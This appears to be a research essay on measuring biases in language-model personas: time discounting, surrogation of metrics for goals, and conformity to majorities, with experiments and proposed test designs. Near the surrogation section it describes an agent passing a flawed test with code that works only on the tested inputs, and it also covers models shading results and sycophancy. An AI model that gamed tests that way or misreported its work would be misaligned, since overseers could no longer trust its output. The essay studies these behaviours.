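With the ordinary-adult persona, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 on the questionnaire and has a median k of 0.018 here, about seven times as high. The persona and the 27 items were the same, but the model was far more patient than people by the first method and less patient by the second. The values also vary enormously from item to item, reaching 0.657 in this condition.

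The medians leave out every item on which the model never switched. When Qwen3-4B plays the heroin patient with reasoning, 24 of the 27 items are left out, so the median of 0.117 describes only three items and understates how often the persona took the immediate money. A missing switching point is also ambiguous in principle, because a model that chose to wait at every amount would not have one either. Binary search also assumes that a model that waits for $200 would wait for $300. If the model's answers are erratic, the search still ends at a precise figure, but starting from a different amount could produce a different figure.

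Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat the sharpness of the switches as a further sign of incoherence, since a difference of one dollar could reverse the answer. That seems too harsh, because any chooser that always gives the same answer to the same question has to switch somewhere. The scatter between items is better evidence that no single discount rate explains the answers.

### When the persona reasons first

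Reasoning shifted the two models' choices in different directions. Qwen3-4B began to favor immediate money even over much larger delayed amounts. Playing the ordinary adult, it took $31 today over $85 in 7 days, giving possible inflation as one reason, and still took the $31 when the alternative was $620. As the heroin patient, it took $20 over $400 a week later and gave no reason beyond stating a preference. That choice implies a discount rate (k) above 2.7, more than 100 times the average for Kirby's patients.

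Qwen3-8B was unusually willing to wait when given the persona of a heroin patient. It chose the later reward on 22 of the 27 original items, and its answers mentioned building better habits and staying focused on recovery. On one item it chose to receive $54 after 117 days instead of $54 at once, reasoning that waiting might help with impulse control. The researchers suggest that the model was drawing on texts about recovery, which praise self-control. The persona's treatment programme may have prompted this, but the model's choices still don't match those of Kirby's patients, who were in the same kind of treatment and discounted about twice as steeply as the comparison group.

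This is a problem for any persona with a hard past. People write about addiction to describe its effects and also to encourage those who are recovering, and a model can follow either kind of text. The same Qwen3-8B persona, offered $69 today or $1,380 in 91 days, took the $69 and mentioned both buying drugs and avoiding relapse in its answer.

The reasoning also did not always match the choice. When Qwen3-4B played a heroin patient, its reasoning favored $14 today over $280 in 19 days, but its answer was "later". When the options were $47 today or $924 in 160 days, its reasoning favored the $47 and it chose the $47. When the later amount was $925, its reasoning was nearly the same, but it chose to wait. A tester who reads only the reasoning would record the wrong choice for the $280 and $925 offers, so the choice and the explanation need separate records.

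### Instructions, roles and countries

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested whether 12 models become more or less patient when the prompt tells them to. Some prompts told the models to be "future-oriented" and others told them to be "present-oriented". The models saw a list of eight choices between an earlier and a later reward, with sums of around 20 cents, and named the question at which they would first switch to the later reward.

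Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, shifted strongly in the intended direction. GPT-4o shifted in the opposite direction, grok-3 and a Gemma model gave the same answer in every trial, and a small Llama model's answers were scattered. The format may partly explain these results, since each model had to work through eight questions and return one number, and the sums were trivial.

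The two responsive models also favoured earlier money when the persona was living through a national disaster and later money when it was a finance minister. No model's choices changed with whether the persona lived in Iran, the United States or Europe. This is consistent with the virtual Global Preference Survey, which reproduced national differences in patience poorly. None of the personas had a personal history, so the experiment did not test whether the two responsive models would react to one.

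### Option order and deadlines

A model may also choose an option because of its place in the list. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested for this by giving each of 30 models 960 versions of one investment question. The choice was between $20,000 in 6 months and a larger sum in 10 years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). They swapped the order of the options, changed their labels, reworded the scenario and, in most versions, added a deadline by which the investor wanted the greatest benefit.

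With no deadline, two Claude models mostly took whichever option came second:

| | Chooses the 10-year option when it is second | When it is first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |

The averages for Haiku and Sonnet mostly reflect the position of the options, although they look like a mild preference for waiting. Showing each order half the time keeps position from favouring one option overall, but it does not reveal whether the model has a preference, so a tester should report the two orders separately. Otherwise, a persona that only changes how strongly the model favours whichever option comes second could appear to change its patience.

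The deadlines test whether a model can take timing into account at all. If the investor needs the money within one, two or five years, only the 6-month option pays in time. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose it in 100% of these cases, after rounding, and the other leading models tested mostly did nearly as well. Most of the open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer chose it less than half the time. Qwen3-4B, which had taken the role of the heroin patient, chose it in 24% of cases, and with a two-year deadline it picked the 10-year investment 82% of the time. A later release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose correctly in 50% of cases because it nearly always picked the option listed first.

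Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeed by following a crude rule, "under 10 years, take the short-term option", rather than by working out which investment can pay out in time. They cite the smaller Claude models, which fall back on option order when the deadline is 20 or 50 years. But the rule gives the right answer at every deadline of one to five years, so results at those deadlines can't show whether the models use the rule or a proper calculation. At 20 years, both investments pay out in time, so the choice depends on preference.

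The deadline test measures comprehension, which researchers need to establish before they interpret a persona's discount rate. A persona may appear impatient only because the model misread the dates. Qwen3-4B's weak results on the test make its heroin-patient persona harder to interpret, and nobody has yet repeated the persona experiment with the models that passed.

### Steering patience and risk

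The same researchers looked inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for the parts that produce these choices. Several methods pointed to the middle and upper layers, roughly the second half of the network, and especially to one component in layer 24 of 36. They then steered the model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations. By the paper's measure, steering at layer 22 multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and steering in the opposite direction favoured immediate options. Stronger steering made the text worse. The measure was based on 20 prompts about courses of action and did not include a discount rate, and the steered model was a different release from the one that had played the heroin patient.

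A model's patience may also be tied to its attitude to risk. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found a direction in several models' activations that ordered their choices between lotteries from cautious to risk-seeking. Steering towards risk-seeking lowered the discount rate implied by the models' choices, making the models more patient, and steering towards caution raised it. They cite the opposite correlation in people, among whom the more risk-averse tend to be more patient.

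In a persona test, a trait could therefore change patience by changing the persona's willingness to take risks. A past addiction might make a persona more willing to gamble, and if the models' link between risk-taking and patience holds, that would make it more patient, which is the opposite of the human finding. So a tester should include a few gambles alongside the delayed rewards. The prompt can also state that the later payment is guaranteed, which removes one sensible reason for a cautious persona to avoid it.

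### Are models more or less patient than people?

Earlier work reached the opposite conclusion about the level of discounting. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number of tokens up to three years after that. The researchers ran the experiment in 22 languages, so they used tokens as a made-up currency to avoid comparing real ones such as dollars and roubles. The larger reward corresponded to interest of 5% to 200% a year.

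GPT-3.5 took the later reward 22% of the time, and this share hardly changed as the interest rose from 5% to 200%, which no ordinary discounting formula fits. GPT-4 responded to the interest but took the later reward only 16% of the time. Goli and Singh fitted an exponential formula that allowed for random choice and estimated GPT-4's discount rate at between about 170% and 220% a year. The human studies they compared this with all found rates below 100%. When GPT-4 explained its thinking before choosing, its rate fell to between 120% and 150%.

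Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, found that every model they analysed discounted future money more steeply than the people in the study they used as a baseline. They offered models a choice between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years, then fitted the hyperbolic discounting formula to the answers. They analysed only models that passed a basic check, such as preferring some money to none.

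Newer models look far more patient in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), which asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 right now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The interest rate that best fitted each model's choices ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models answered consistently, and when the prompt stated which interest rate to use, the models tested this way applied it correctly at least 94% of the time. The user's name made almost no difference. Across six models, 36 names associated with Black and white men and women explained 0.3% of the variation in scores, while the choice of model explained 98%.

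These studies report their results in different units. They are easier to compare if we convert each result to the payment in one year that would be valued the same as $100 now.

| | Sum in a year that matches $100 now |
|---|---|
| People dependent on heroin, Kirby | about $1,010 |
| People who did not use drugs, Kirby | about $575 |
| People in two Danish studies cited by Goli and Singh | $125 to $128 |
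| Qwen3-4B, ordinary adult, median switching point | about $760 |
| GPT-4, answer only | about $270 to $320 |
| GPT-4, explanation first | about $220 to $250 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary adult, questionnaire | about $190 |
| 16 models in EconEvals | $104 to $112 |

The table is only a rough guide, because the Kirby and Qwen figures extrapolate the hyperbolic formula beyond the questionnaire's delays, which are mostly weeks or months, and Goli and Singh's year starts a month in the future. The human figures differ so much that the choice of baseline can decide whether a model counts as patient. GPT-4 is much less patient than the Danes but more patient than Kirby's comparison group, and the "patient" Qwen3-4B would also count as impatient beside the Danes. Some of the disagreement about models therefore comes from differences between the human studies.

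The rest has several possible causes, and no experiment has separated them all. One is that the models differ. GPT-3.5's choices did not respond to interest rates, which suggests that some early results reflect weak reasoning about money. But newer models are not always more patient. In EconEvals, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 11.3%, twice that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The question format also differs. The models in EconEvals chose on behalf of a user and had to give reasons, which encourages them to answer as a financial adviser would. Goli and Singh told their models to imagine being a survey participant and, in the main version, to answer without explaining. Similarly, the two responsive models in Mazyaki and colleagues' study leaned towards later rewards when told to act as an AI assistant. Any persona, even one with an irrelevant history, takes the model out of the adviser's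 role, and that alone may change its patience.

A single model's patience can vary with the language of the prompt. In the answer-only version, GPT-4 took the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. It was a little more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future in the present tense, and some studies report the same pattern among speakers of those languages. But the ranking of individual languages changed across models and methods, so results in one language don't reliably predict results in another.

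Scoring may matter most, since changing it raises Qwen3-4B's figure from $190 to $760 with the same model, persona and language. The range of offers also limits which discount rates a study can measure. EconEvals offered at most $120 for a one-year delay, so it could not have measured a rate as high as that of Kirby's participants, although the models' choices usually changed well inside the range.

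### Is there any present bias?

None of these experiments with language models reports the comparison that would show present bias, in which the same pair of rewards is offered once with the earlier one available now and once with both delayed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use the term "present bias" for Qwen3-4B's preference for immediate money, but the smaller reward in Kirby's questionnaire is always available today, so their results show only impatience. The same is true of the experiment by Ross and colleagues. Goli and Singh set the earlier reward a month away to exclude present bias, so GPT-4's high discount rate must have some other source.

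In EconEvals, the implied interest rate was highest for the one-month delay in nine of the 16 models, which is consistent with present bias. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was 24.8% for one month and 9.0% for five years. Fish and colleagues suggest that the models' choices may reflect the trouble of waiting for a payment, and one Gemini answer included the argument that an extra $5 was not worth keeping track of for a month. They also mention hyperbolic discounting as an explanation. Five models, four of them Claude models, had their highest rate at five years, which neither explanation predicts.

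Coletta and colleagues came closest to testing present bias directly. They had GPT-4 produce example decisions for several tasks and trained a small neural network to imitate them. One task was the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can have a small treat now or a larger one after a wait. It has the same limitation as Kirby's questionnaire. In another task, a student chooses which day to write a report, and misses a good film that day. This could reveal present bias if the student first made a plan and then had a chance to abandon it on the day. The researchers say their method replicated well-established human findings, but a network trained on GPT-4's examples provides only indirect evidence about GPT-4's own choices.

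A direct test would require few resources, and the experiment in rural China already provides human figures for comparison. A tester could give a model the same pairs of choices, using personas with and without a childhood in poverty, and count the reversals in each direction. Reversals that are equally common in both directions are noise. Present bias would appear if more personas took the money today but waited when both payments were half a year off than did the opposite.

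## Testing surrogation: does the measure replace the goal?

To test for surrogation, a researcher has to give the persona a goal, an imperfect measure of that goal, and a choice in which the two conflict. Even then, choosing the option with the better score doesn't prove surrogation, because the persona may still be able to identify that option as worse for the goal.

### Three reasons to favour the measure

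*Let Me Explain!*, a *Strategic Finance* magazine article about an experiment by the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley, describes an IT help desk whose managers want quick, reliable repairs. The managers judge each technician by the number of tickets closed per shift, so technicians sometimes pick easy tickets and leave difficult ones waiting for weeks.

A technician who favors easy tickets over difficult ones could have any of three reasons. She may have come to believe that good service consists of closing many tickets, which is surrogation. She may know that the difficult tickets matter more but want to look good on the count, which is gaming. Or the company may pay her per ticket, and she does the work it pays for. This need not go against the company's wishes, because the company chose the pay scheme and may want the easy tickets closed.

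Confusion and gaming can occur in the same organisation. Bill Tayler, who helped coin the term surrogation, and the doctoral student Michael Harris blame surrogation for the account fraud scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo. They argue that management let a cross-selling figure, the number of products sold to existing customers, replace the bank's strategy of building long-term relationships. That may well be true of the managers, but an employee who opened an account the customer had never asked for can hardly have mistaken this for building a relationship, so the frauds themselves look more like gaming.

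### Experiments on pay and measures

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether pay makes surrogation worse. In two experiments, participants surrogated more when their pay depended on one measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several. They explain this by attribute substitution, the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Pay can't be the whole explanation, because participants kept surrogating after the researchers removed the incentive or changed it so that maximising the measure had a cost.

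*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), a later paper by the same three researchers, tested whether it matters who sets the strategy. Participants who chose the strategy themselves surrogated less, but deliberating about it without choosing it made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that surrogating managers have simply forgotten the strategy, since discussing it should also remind them of it.

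People can surrogate even when no money depends on the measure. The research talk *Surrogation* reports that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause it. Paul Black, Tom Meservy, Tayler and Jeff Williams found the same in a published study, even when participants were told that the measure counted no more than others towards their pay. This is the most useful human result for a persona test, because showing a measure without paying for it largely removes one innocent explanation, that people are gaming the measure. Gaming remains possible, since a visible measure suggests that somebody is watching it.

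*Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that a flexible measurement system lowered surrogation in product innovation decisions when the business environment was changing quickly and choosing one investment meant giving up another.

### When following the measure pays

Some experiments can't separate surrogation from a response to pay incentives. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They had to cut costs by changing the chemicals, choosing from nine alternatives proposed by a consultant, each with its own cost saving and drop in water quality. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range. Akinyele used the number of the chosen alternative, from 1 to 9, as the measure of surrogation.

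Half the participants received a fixed $5 on top of a participation fee, and the other half received 20% of the plant's savings, converted from an experimental currency. The average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with a share of the savings, a large difference of about one standard deviation.

But someone who earns a fifth of the savings has a financial reason to choose larger savings, whatever they believe about the water. The fixed-pay participants had no such reason, but they also saw the savings figures. Without a group that saw no measure, nobody can tell whether the fixed-pay average of 4.56 includes any surrogation. The savings are also a poor stand-in for water safety because they measure a separate goal that competes with it. A participant may have weighed the two goals and knowingly accepted worse water.

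Akinyele also varied the city council's attitude. Half the participants read that the council wanted the largest saving regardless of the consultant's warnings, and the other half read that it took warnings into account. The first group averaged 6.03 and the second 5.58. That difference could easily be due to chance, although a test with groups of 40 could miss a moderate effect.

### Bets on chess games

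Bentley's experiment separates surrogation from gaming by continuing after the reason for gaming has gone. Experienced chess players looked at positions from games and bet on whether white or black would win. With each board they saw the material count, which depends only on the pieces left and ignores where they stand. The engine score, which the players did not see, also takes position into account and is a better guide to who is winning. Strategic Finance gives two boards as an example:

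| | Engine score | Material count |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage mostly in pieces | 4.34 | 4 |
| Advantage mostly in position | 4.36 | 0 |

An experienced player should bet about the same on boards with an advantage in pieces as on boards with an advantage in position. Bentley therefore measured bias as the average bet on the first kind of board minus the average bet on the second.

Players in the employee role judged 10 boards in each of three rounds. They bet for themselves in the first and third rounds and on behalf of a boss in the second. After the second round, the boss split a bonus among four employees, having seen their bets and the material counts but not the boards or the outcomes. All employees wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but the boss read these explanations in only one of the two groups.

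When the boss could not read the explanations, the bias rose in the second round. An employee who wanted a bonus had good reason to bet as the material count suggested, so this rise is not evidence of surrogation. But the bias remained in the third round, when it no longer earned the employees anything. Employees whose boss read the explanations changed their bets little across the rounds.

Both groups wrote explanations, so having a reader must have prevented the bias, rather than the writing itself. It is less certain that the third round shows a changed belief rather than a habit. Bentley found a larger effect among people with a strong preference for consistency, which fits his view that people adjust their beliefs to match what they have been doing. But people who value consistency may also be slower to drop a habit.

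### A ward manager and the length of stay

The same logic works for a persona. Suppose the prompt describes the manager of a hospital ward for patients who have had hip surgery. Her goal is for as many patients as possible to be walking unaided three months later, and the prompt states that the hospital will judge her year by this alone. She has money for one of two changes:

- Option A is a discharge team that arranges paperwork and transport early. The average stay falls from 8 days to 6, and the physiotherapists expect recovery to stay about the same.
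- Option B is an extra physiotherapy session each day. The average stay falls from 8 days to 7.5, and the physiotherapists expect more patients to walk unaided, though they can't say how many.

The prompt is deliberately vague about recovery. If it gave an exact recovery figure for each option, a capable model would probably choose B nearly every time, and the test could not detect any influence of the measure. With vague information, some choices of A are reasonable, so a tester can't count every choice of A as surrogation and has to compare prompts that differ only in the measure.

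All the prompts include the same facts about both options, including the lengths of stay and the fact that neither option is likely to change patients' pain scores, which matters only for the last condition. The description of the ward's monthly report differs between prompts. The percentages are invented.

| Condition | What the prompt says about the report | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | It shows the ward's electricity use. | 35% |
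| Measure shown | It shows the average length of stay. | 62% |
| Measure paid | It shows the average length of stay, and the manager's bonus rises as the stay falls. | 85% |
| Two measures | It shows the average length of stay and the average pain score. | 48% |

The surrogation effect is 27 points, the difference between 62% and 35%. In both conditions, the prompt defines success as recovery, and the persona has the same information about the two options. Electricity use has the same role as the green front door in the poverty example, because it gives the persona a report to read without measuring recovery.

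With 100 runs per condition, the margin of error on the 27-point difference is about 13 points. This margin covers only the randomness of the model's answers to this one scenario. To draw conclusions about surrogation in general, a tester also needs other settings, such as a school with exam scores or a charity that counts the meals it serves.

The bonus raises the rate by a further 23 points, but this increase is weak evidence of surrogation, because a persona that takes the bonus into account may be gaming the measure or following its pay. A more informative version uses a bonus that rises with the number of patients walking unaided, while the report still shows the length of stay. Choosing A then costs the persona money. If showing the length of stay still pushes it towards A, neither pay nor gaming for a bonus can explain the shift. This matches the condition in which Choi and colleagues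 made it costly to maximise the measure.

The condition with two measures tests whether the model reproduces their other finding, that several measures of a goal produce less surrogation than one. They tied pay to the measures, so a close replication would also add a bonus and compare the result with the 85%. The two options must score equally on the second measure. If the report instead showed walking speed, which extra physiotherapy would improve, a persona that merely counted measures would find one favouring each option. It would then choose A less often without paying more attention to the goal.

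### What the report might imply

A model may have a sensible reason to react to the report. Hospitals often track length of stay because they are short of beds, so a model reading about such a report may assume that other patients are waiting. Sending people home sooner would then help those patients, a benefit that isn't stated in the prompt. Gui and Toubia found the same problem with prices.

The remedy, as with the poverty persona's savings, is to state the missing fact in the prompt. Here the prompt says that the ward always has free beds and that no other ward needs them. The tester then checks how much of the 27 points remains.

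The prompt also has to state what the employer wants, as Akinyele's water plant shows. If what the hospital wants is unclear, a monthly report on the length of stay is a hint about it, and a persona that acts on the hint is trying to do its job.

### Asking the persona about its goal

The choices show whether the measure influences the persona, but they don't fully separate confusing the measure with the goal from gaming the measure. A persona may choose A because it expects somebody to read the report, even though the prompt says that only recovery counts. So after the choice, the tester should ask two questions: "What is your goal as manager of this ward?" and "Which option will leave more patients walking unaided?" Asking them first would remind the persona of the goal.

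The question about the goal is easy because the prompt contains the answer, which most models will probably repeat. A persona that instead answers "to reduce the length of stay" has replaced the goal with the measure. The question about the options is more informative. If a persona chooses A and says that A will help more patients walk, although the physiotherapists expect otherwise, it is treating a short stay as recovery. If it chooses A but says that B will help more patients and A will look better in the report, it is gaming the measure.

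These answers are weaker evidence than the choices, because a model's reasoning and its choice can disagree, as Qwen3-4B's did in the discounting experiments. A model can also invent a respectable reason after choosing. The tester should therefore state how often each explanation occurs in each condition. The tester should conclude that the model is confused only if belief in A and the choice of A both rise when the report shows the length of stay.

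Thinking harder may reduce surrogation in people. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, which recorded participants' brain activity, longer response times and greater activity were associated with less surrogation. Participants' brains also processed phrases about measures more like concrete words and phrases about strategy more like abstract ones, which may be why a measure is easier to keep in mind. The association with response time doesn't prove that slowing people down would help, and a model's written steps are not the same as a person's effort. But it would be easy to run each condition twice, once with a one-word answer and once with reasoning first, to see whether the 27 points change.

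### Testing persistence in one conversation

A tester can also adapt Bentley's three rounds. The persona makes several ward decisions without a bonus, then several with a bonus for short stays, and several more after the hospital abolishes the bonus. If it favours the measure more in the last round than in the first, the incentive has had a lasting effect.

An ordinary language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so all three rounds have to take place in a single conversation. The prompt then contains the model's earlier answers, and the model may continue their pattern. As a control, the tester can give the model the same series of earlier answers without mentioning a bonus. If the persona favours short stays just as much afterwards, it is copying its previous answers, and the incentive had no effect beyond changing those answers.

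### Years of work under targets

A career spent working under targets is a natural life-experience trait for this test. One prompt says the manager has worked for 15 years on wards with length-of-stay targets, and the control prompt says she has worked for 15 years on wards on the third floor. The tester runs both prompts with and without the measure in the report.

Suppose the control persona chooses A in 35% of runs without the measure and 62% with it, as before, while the persona with a history of targets goes from 40% to 80%. The measure shifts the control persona by 27 points and the other by 40, so the trait adds 13 points to surrogation. If the second persona had instead gone from 55% to 82%, the trait would have made her more likely to choose short stays in general, but the measure would have shifted both personas by the same 27 points.

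Estimating a difference between two differences takes a lot of data. With 100 runs in each of the four conditions, the margin of error on the 13-point difference is about 18 points, so the result could be due to chance. With 400 runs in each, the margin falls to about 9 points.

The human experiments above varied the pay, the measures and the manager's part in choosing the strategy, so they provide no baseline for how a career spent working under targets affects surrogation. They do suggest testing the persona's part in choosing the strategy. The prompt could say that one persona chose the ward's recovery strategy herself, and that another joined the discussions but left the choice to the hospital board. If the model follows the human pattern in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, only the first persona should surrogate less than a manager who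 had no part in the selection.

### Evidence from language models

There may be no published experiment yet that tests a language model for surrogation in this way. The nearest result comes from *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026), which studied models used as research assistants. The models produced intermediate variables, which are figures that researchers feed into a later analysis. When the prompt revealed the purpose of that analysis, the figures changed systematically, and the results looked better on the data at hand but generalised less well.

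The outcome resembles surrogation because a score improves while the quality it should indicate gets worse, but it doesn't show that the model confused the two. The model may treat the stated purpose as part of its instructions and adjust the figures to be helpful, which is closer to pursuing a measure because one is paid for it. The paper compares the model to an employee who knows how others will evaluate or use her work and may rationally optimise for that. It places much of the responsibility on the people who write the prompt.

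The same ambiguity arises when an automatic test is used to judge agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and it writes code that returns the right answer for the only three inputs in the test but fails on all others. The agent is gaming the test if it writes in its notes that the program is still broken but will pass, whereas writing that the program must work because it passes is closer to surrogation. Training could also produce such code without either belief, since rewarding a model for passing tests reinforces any code that passes them.

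Counting how often agents exploit flawed tests therefore can't establish surrogation. A better experiment would borrow the ward manager's comparison. In every run, the agent would get the same repair task and the same three examples, and would be told that success means a program that works on all inputs. Only half the runs would display a score for the examples passed. The researcher would then check whether the score makes the agent more likely to submit a program that fails on other inputs, and ask the agent whether it expects the program to work on them.

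## Testing conformity to a majority

To measure conformity, a tester asks a model the same question twice, once with no other answers in the prompt and once with several people agreeing on a different answer. The increase in errors is the effect of the group. This effect is a bias only if the other people's answers were a poor reason to switch, which depends on how hard the question is and how much those people know.

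### Asch's lines

In Asch's experiment, each participant saw a line and had to say which of three others, all clearly different in length, matched it. The other people in the room, usually seven to nine, secretly worked for Asch. They answered first, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all named the same wrong line. People who do the task alone almost never err, but Asch's participants went along with the group on about a third of those 12 trials. Reported rates range from 32% to 37%, partly because Asch published several versions of the experiment.

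According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which retells the experiment, participants erred on 2.8% of trials against one opponent, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three. Three opponents were enough for the full effect. When participants had one ally who gave the correct answer, the error rate fell to about 5.5%.

*Culture and Conformity* (Rod Bond and Peter Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments of this type from 17 countries. People conformed more in collectivist countries, where the culture puts the group first, than in individualist ones. In the United States, conformity had fallen since the 1950s. Asch's one-third conformity rate is therefore a baseline for American students of his time, and a model given a persona from another country or decade should be compared with a different baseline.

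### Three reasons to agree

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence. Under informational influence, people follow others because the others may know better. Under normative influence, they follow to be accepted or to avoid a conflict. A participant who hears seven people name the wrong line may start to doubt her own eyes and change her mind as well as her answer, or she may change only her answer to avoid looking foolish.

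A chatbot may also agree with its user to please them, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy requires only one person with an opinion. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, treat it as separate from conformity because the peers in a conformity test agree with one another and never address the model. In practice the two are easy to confuse, since the peers' answers often reach the model inside the user's message.

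A model's response to a group also doesn't reliably predict its response to one confident person. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, tested seven models with CogMir, their collection of simulated social experiments. Most gave in more often to a single user who claimed to be an expert than to a group of peers. A useful control is to have the user suggest the wrong answer with no peers present.

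### When following the group is rational

Suppose a persona is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options. Three peers, who worked independently and are each right 70% of the time, all choose the other option. The odds on the persona's answer start at 80 to 20, or 4. By Bayes' rule, each dissenting peer multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, the chance that the peer is wrong divided by the chance that the peer is right:

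Odds = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7)^3 = 4 × 0.079 = 0.31

Odds of 0.31 correspond to a probability of 0.31/1.31, or about 24%, so the persona should switch. If it had been 99.9% sure at the start, its odds would have fallen from 999 to about 79, so it should have kept its answer. The table also gives the result for seven peers, a number that several experiments with models use.

| Confidence before hearing the peers | After three dissenting peers | After seven |
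|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 73% |

These figures assume that the peers are independent. If two of the three had copied the other, all three would count as a single peer, and 80% would fall only to 63%.

Going along with the majority can be rational even when the question is easy. Almost everyone judges Asch's lines correctly, and if a persona assumes that its peers are right 99% of the time, three peers who independently disagree with it outweigh even 99.9% confidence in its own answer. The best reason for the persona to keep its answer is that three such peers would hardly ever make the same mistake independently, so a trick or a shared confusion is more likely.

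A test of conformity bias needs an easy question and a measure of how often the persona gets it wrong when answering alone. The prompt must also state how often the peers are right and whether they answered separately.

### Wrong majorities on reasoning problems

BenchForm, the benchmark that Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) introduced in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, has 3,299 multiple-choice problems in logic and language. The researchers chose difficult problems on purpose, because people conform more when a task is hard. They tested 11 models, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3.1 405B, under five protocols:

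- **Raw:** the model answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** six other agents give the right answer first.
- **Wrong Guidance:** the six agents all give the same wrong answer first.
- **Trust:** the agents are right in several earlier rounds and wrong in the last.
- **Doubt:** the agents are wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last.

Nobody tells the model which answers were correct. For the last three protocols, the conformity rate is the share of problems that the model solved alone but got wrong after seeing the others' responses.

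| | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Only the first two columns measure how often a model follows a wrong majority. In the Doubt protocol, the majority's last answer is correct, so a model that gets the problem wrong has gone against the group. Calling this conformity is misleading, although the wrong answer shows that the earlier rounds influenced the model.

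Some of the changed answers may also be reasonable. A model has good reason to put some trust in peers who were right in every earlier round, and to doubt peers who gave a run of wrong answers. BenchForm doesn't record how sure a model was of each answer, so we can't tell how many of GPT-4o's switches went against the evidence. Small models probably did follow the group too readily. Qwen2 7B, for example, switched to the wrong answer on 95.3% of the problems it had solved alone.

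Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain 514 answers that had changed under the group's influence. Llama 3 70B reported conforming in 63% of its cases, but Qwen2 72B did so in only 3%. A tester who relied on these explanations would conclude that Qwen rarely conforms, even though its answers changed about as often as those of other large models.

### Easy, uncertain and unknowable questions

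CogMir shows that a model's conformity depends heavily on the question. It used one set of 100 questions whose answers every model knew, such as which country New York is in, and another set whose answers no model could know, such as the weather on a particular day in 2027. Before the model answered, seven simulated people gave the same answer, which was wrong whenever the question had a known answer.

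| | Follows on known questions | Follows on unknowable questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99.9% |
| Claude 2 | 5.1% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.0% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues report that, averaged across conditions, the models conformed about as much as people do. But that average combines rates near zero with rates near 100%, and few of the models behaved like Asch's participants in any single condition. On the easy questions, where following the majority is hardest to justify, none of the seven models conformed more than 7% of the time. Following is easier to justify on a question like the weather in 2027, where the model has no better answer of its own.

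*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) went further by stating how reliable the advisors were. The study gave each of nine models one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisors. In the medical task, for example, a symptom pointed to the right diagnosis 66.7% of the time, and each advising clinician was right equally often. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each kind of evidence. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a higher weight means the model relied on the evidence too much.

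| Task | Reliability of each clue or advisor | Weight of the private clue | Weight of a human advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |

The models gave AI and human advisors almost exactly the same weights. The researchers conclude that high uncertainty pushes models towards something like normative influence. Support for this conclusion is thin because each level of uncertainty used a different task, and the models may defer more on legal questions. At 55%, the evidence is also so weak that stating 57% confidence instead of 55% raises the weight from 1 to 1.4. This could inflate the legal figures, though it wouldn't explain why advisors counted for more than the private clue. Relying too heavily on advice is also different from wanting approval, and the experiment didn't vary the desire for approval.

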